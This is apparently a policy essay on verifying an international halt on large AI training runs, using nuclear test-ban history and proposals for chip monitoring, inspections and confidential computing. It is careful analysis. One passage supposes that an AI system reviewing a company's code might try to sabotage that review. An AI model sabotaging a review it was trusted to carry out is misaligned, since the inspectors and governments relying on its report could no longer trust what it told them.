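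Staff remember what they worked on, even if someone has deleted the files. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview people at a facility, and Scher would extend interviews to researchers likely to know about forbidden work. The interviewee's home government might sit in to prevent mistreatment, but its presence could also keep a frightened employee from talking. Scher lists lie detectors as an extra check but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

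Scher also proposes that AI systems review the code at companies that could plausibly do forbidden research. The reviewing system could report, for example, that a program contained a new training method, without showing the program to a foreign inspector. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code. They would also have to trust that the reviewing system was competent, resistant to manipulation and not trying to sabotage the review.

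Reviewing training code could even expose research done elsewhere. A secret project with few chips might develop a new method and then want to use it in a larger run at a monitored data center. Reviewers who found an unfamiliar method in that run's code would have reason to ask where it came from.

### Why the warning must come during the run

Late evidence of a nuclear test may still leave time to respond, but an AI model can be used as soon as its training ends. If monitors discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

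Even the deadlines in MIRI's draft may be too long to catch runs near its limit. A government that asks another to explain itself may wait five days for an answer. If the council then approved an inspection at once, inspectors might need another day to get in. Since 10,000 H100s could pass the limit in little more than a day, the run could be over before the answer arrived. A run a hundred times as large would take the same chips months, leaving time for an inspection if monitors noticed it early.

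Permanent auditors, automatic triggers, and the rule that chips must stay off until someone can verify their use have an advantage here, because they don't depend on a government building a case first. A challenge inspection is better suited to a long run, or to finding an undeclared data center before it starts operating.

Discovering a training run after it has finished can still help. A government that expects to lose its chips or face sanctions may decide not to cheat, even if the penalty would come after the run. A forbidden model also needs chips to run on, so monitors might be able to restrict its use. But Scher points out that inference takes relatively few chips, and inspectors would have to find virtually all of them to be confident that nobody was using the model.

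### Access that reveals compliance also reveals secrets

A government may refuse an inspection even if it has complied. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an arms control deal must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive without giving the monitoring state a dangerous military advantage, and that these two requirements often conflict.

They express the first requirement in a model in which one state may secretly arm itself. If the other monitors it only from outside, a deal can hold when

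*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the deal can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *δ* discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

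Admitting inspectors raises *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government in a war. If they learn too much, their government may be tempted to break the deal and exploit its advantage. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no deal is possible when no level of access satisfies both sides. Their model includes missed violations but not false alarms, so it leaves out one of the main drawbacks of inspecting data centers.

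A treaty that automatically treated refusing an inspection as guilt could repeat a mistake made in Iraq. In the 1990s, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff from the office that hid his weapons programs. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself, while American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. The misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

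The 1987 missile treaty shows that states can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. As in the talks on chemical weapons, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then backed away. Negotiators settled on continuous access to one production plant and a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk to protect their secrets better.

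Data centers are a harder case because the same chips can serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons program. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what work they are doing. Daley warns that the answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and which sites support its national security. An adversary could learn even more by combining innocent-looking reports with satellite images and hiring records, or by storing the reports until it has better AI systems to interpret them.

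Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. A government afraid of spying would restrict access, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would cite that doubt to demand more access, and the demand would increase the fear of spying.

### Can inspectors learn less and still do their job?

One way to protect secrets is to limit what inspectors check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring equipment. Inspectors would not need to see what the chips are computing, but they would depend on the monitoring equipment, which is not yet ready to withstand a determined government.

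The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers. This would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but it could also leave the least scrutiny where a government would have the best chance of hiding a run. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might find the arrangement unfair.

Computers could also do some of the inspecting. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program beforehand to make sure it keeps only what it needs. A technique called confidential computing runs an agreed program on private data inside protected hardware and releases only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach. Harack thinks it is probably good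 enough to protect commercial secrets but would not rely on it against the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee, which would take years of further work.

Daley wants every monitoring channel to have what he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state, and filterability could not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

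Choussat and Khoja would accept the leaks because, they argue, governments can already steal AI companies' secrets so easily that auditors would not change much. That may be partly true of commercial research, though a government that can steal some secrets with effort would still gain from being handed all of them. The argument is much weaker for military data centers, where a leak could damage more than a country's lead in AI. A government unwilling to let anyone check the work at such a site could instead switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would reveal much less about the work, but the country's armed forces would be unable to use the chips.

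## How much certainty is enough, and who decides?

No monitoring system can detect every violation, so governments must decide how much doubt they will accept. In the 1980s American officials used a standard called effective verification, under which monitors must detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. A test ban can meet this standard even if monitors miss very small explosions, because one small test rarely changes the balance of power. Some people expect that a single forbidden training run could change that balance. If they are right, monitors of a training halt would have to miss far fewer violations.

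### A violation that matters, detected in time

To apply the standard, a government estimates how large a violation would have to be to threaten it, how long a rival would need to benefit from it, and how long its own response would take. If a rival needed three years to build a threatening force of banned missiles and a response took one year, monitors would have two years to notice. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, part of the case for ratifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was that the United States could "detect any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately".

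Some conservatives thought this standard was too lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the assumption that small violations are "irrelevant" because a cheat gains little from them, and said Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Even a minor violation can be worth knowing about, since it shows a government is willing to cheat. But no instrument detects violations of every size, so a government that insisted on catching them all would have to reject almost any treaty.

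In *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the physicist Allan Krass compared the competing standards. In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, reasoning that small changes hardly matter when both sides have huge arsenals. Krass thought officials who spoke of "effective" verification in the early 1980s wanted something stricter, because they saw value in even a slight military advantage. He concluded that the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Supporters of the 1987 treaty soon promised much the same thing and called it effective verification.

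Krass also wrote in the same SIPRI study that arguments about verification often stand in for deeper disagreements about military doctrine and whether arms control is a good idea. A politician who calls a treaty unverifiable may simply not want it.

Negotiators can make the standard easier to meet by choosing limits that monitors can check. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith 2020) argues that they did this for the 1987 treaty and for START, the later treaty on long-range weapons. Most proposals for a training halt instead base the limit on which runs would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose their limit because they feared what a larger run might produce, although it is far below what satellites can reliably detect. Raising it to that level would make it easier to verify, but would also permit the runs they consider dangerous.

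### Each government judges for itself

The United States and the Soviet Union never set up an independent body to rule on violations of their weapons treaties. Each country collected its own data and decided for itself whether the other was complying (UNIDIR, 2019). They discussed their doubts in joint commissions, an approach that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, considers effective.

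A treaty may also have to satisfy several institutions within a country. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), an American president who submits a treaty to the Senate must include a formal assessment of how well the country can verify it. The intelligence agencies will probably add their own assessment of how well they can monitor it. Two-thirds of the senators voting must then approve, so 34 of the 100 can always block a treaty if they think too much doubt remains.

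The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the American debate over a test ban from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She found that the dominant US assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. Drawing on her history, Daley explains that seismologists could measure the smallest tremor their instruments could detect and how often they raised false alarms, but politicians decided how much risk to tolerate. The rival demands of 1963 for three and seven inspections a year were political choices.

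In the debate over decoupling, opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat would find suitable rock and build a good cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen to a country that got caught. The Sterling explosion of 1966 narrowed the dispute by showing a decoupling factor of about 70, after which nobody could safely assume the factor of 300 that Latter's group had calculated. But opponents could still say that any chance of a hidden test was too much, and no measurement could prove them wrong.

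Officials can also exaggerate technical doubts. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two older treaties that limited the size of underground nuclear explosions. Van der Vink and Paine argue in *The Politics of Verification* that people who wanted nuclear testing to continue misrepresented the uncertainties. More recently, Batool argues in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the United States can use its unproven charge of Chinese testing to press for talks and to make a return to testing seem normal.

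### The Senate's vote of 1999

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate rejected the CTBT, with 48 senators voting for it, 19 fewer than it needed, and 51 against. Many opponents said the United States could not verify the treaty because other countries could hide small or decoupled tests.

Pierce Corden, a former American arms-control official, points out that verification was not the only issue. A week before the vote, the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* argued that without testing, the United States could not keep its own weapons safe and reliable, an objection that better seismometers would not have answered.

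The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, responded to both arguments in 2002. Their report found that the treaty's network could detect and identify explosions of about 100 tonnes in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It also found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if it committed enough resources. The committee judged that having no ban could endanger the United States more than any cheating that monitors might miss.

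A training halt that monitors could verify only imperfectly might still be safer than no halt, or it might give an advantage to whichever country cheated. Whether the halt would be safer depends on how dangerous unrestricted training would be, as well as on how good the monitoring is.

The 2012 update found that seismic monitoring and the upkeep of American weapons had both improved since the first report. These findings further weakened the technical case against the treaty, but the United States still has not ratified it.

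### Testing a monitoring system before there was a treaty

Scientists from rival countries can agree on how to measure something long before their governments agree to ban it. Seismologists had met at the disarmament conference in Geneva from time to time since 1958. After a meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce concrete results. Rodolfo Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that many delegations took up their idea of a continuing group with a clear mandate. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976.

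Within two years the group had included experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states and neutral countries such as Sweden. Its chairmen were Swedish. Its scientific secretary was Frode Ringdal, the Norwegian seismologist who later helped to develop threshold monitoring. The group ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes as signals:

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
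|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 133 |
| Length | 2 months | 42 days | 5 years |
| Data centers | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |

The numbers of countries and stations for the last test are from 1996.

In 1984 the stations sent only brief measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave, over a network that weather services use. *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (Conference on Disarmament, 1986) notes that the stations were very unevenly spread around the world. A shorter progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1986) concludes that the network generally carried the data without distortion in many regions and that most of the group's procedures worked.

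The progress report also records that some delegations wanted to tie the group's work to progress on a treaty, while others said this was outside a technical group's responsibilities. The experts carried on, although a treaty was still ten years away.

In 1991 most stations also sent recordings of the waves themselves. Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that communications worked very well, but the seismic results were mixed. Analysts could match fewer than half of the reported wave arrivals to an event. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in the reports of all four data centers. After 15 years the group had not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, though it called the subject crucial. It had concentrated on collecting and sharing evidence and left governments to interpret it.

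For the last test, the group used a single data center, so nobody had to reconcile four sets of results. The *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) found that one center could handle the expected amount of data and publish its analysis on time. Detection was still much better in some regions than in others.

Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, added practical lessons from the test. Recruiting countries took much longer than planned, and many needed money or technical help from others. The test benefited from evaluators who understood the system but did not run it. The network could not yet locate events to within 1,000 square kilometers in all continental areas. CTBT inspectors may search no more than that area, so a less precise location might send them to the wrong place.

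Governments completed the treaty while this test was running. The experts could not make governments want a ban, but they had a working design ready when governments did. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty's network were taking part in the test. The Arlington center, which located the Kara Sea tremor within an hour in 1997, kept working until 2000, and its software went to Vienna.

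### What would an AI counterpart need?

A similar group for AI would need experts from the United States and China, a mandate that outlasted individual meetings, and agreement on what evidence to exchange. It would be harder to run than the seismologists' group, because records from a working data center can reveal a company's or an army's secrets, while the seismologists could use earthquakes, which belong to nobody, as test signals.

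Daley considers the seismologists' group an imperfect model, partly because it took twenty years and worked within an established system of arms control talks. He proposes short cycles of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

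He also wants the testers to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds them, have others repeat their work and publish margins of error. A panel could handle the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without revealing its methods, but only if both governments trusted it. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new technical objection each time an agreement came close.

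Several trials in 2026 tested parts of such a system. Amodo has been running its pilot on a rack of chips, and a government-funded team has controlled the tests at Lucid Computing's site in Europe. According to Harack, more than one organization supplied private data for the demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and each could keep its data hidden from the others.

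These trials are useful preparation, but the participants were not adversaries as Moscow and Washington were in 1984. None of the three trials had American and Chinese government experts testing the same equipment. The channel the two countries agreed to set up in September is for handling AI incidents, not for testing how to verify an agreement.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

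Daley argues that an improvement in monitoring can make governments less willing to accept it. His example is a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China each declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise.

Better software for analyzing the monitoring data would help each side find undeclared runs, but it would also help them learn other things, such as how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government that feared this would hand over less data. The other side would then be less sure that no undeclared run had taken place and would demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

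This fear dates from the start of nuclear arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, in stages. Krass writes in the SIPRI study that the first important argument with the Soviet Union was about how the controls would relate to eliminating nuclear weapons, not about how much inspection was necessary. The Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

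Governments have sometimes escaped this spiral. The negotiations of 1982 to 1990 produced new ways to verify limits on nuclear tests and, according to van der Vink and Paine, changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying. Closer monitoring can therefore build confidence as well as suspicion. Daley's argument is also untested for AI, since no rival governments have tried to monitor each other's training.

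The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues is more hopeful about the technology. They judge that governments could not verify rules about computing in data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work.

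One proposed system would need special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked. Programs there could examine records of past computing without revealing them to the other side. If this worked, it would reduce the fear of spying that sets off Daley's spiral. But a rival could still combine the results with satellite images and other intelligence, and politicians at home could still refuse to trust the hardware.

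Daley and the Oxford group therefore disagree less than they seem to. Engineers might build a good system within five years, and governments might still reject it. Five years is also a long time in AI. In April 2026, the year after the Oxford report came out, Harack still thought a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### When one violation could be decisive

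A country that wants an advanced nuclear weapon usually has to break a test ban more than once. The National Research Council thought that Russia and China would each need several tests of over a kiloton to deploy a new type of strategic weapon, so monitors would have several chances to catch them. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each of five tests, they would detect at least one 97% of the time. If developing a banned AI system took only one training run, monitors with the same 50% chance would miss the violation half the time.

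Deterrence would be harder too. By Avenhaus's formula, if a violator stood to gain 99 times what it would lose if caught, deterring it would require a better than 99% chance of detection. Nothing in the published trials suggests that monitors could detect a hidden run that reliably.

People who expect slower progress can accept weaker monitoring. If a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, as the AI Futures Project expects under its plan, monitors could miss it for years and still give a useful warning. But if any run above the limit set by Scher and colleagues might be decisive, effective verification would mean detecting every one, the standard the strictest critics demanded in the 1980s.

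Detecting a violation is also useless without a response. Edward Ifft, a former American arms-control official, asks whether monitors of any agreement can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what happens then. He thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part. Daley proposes that governments agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, which would save time during a training run that lasts only weeks.

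Daley's deal works only if neither country expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to let a rival monitor it, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.
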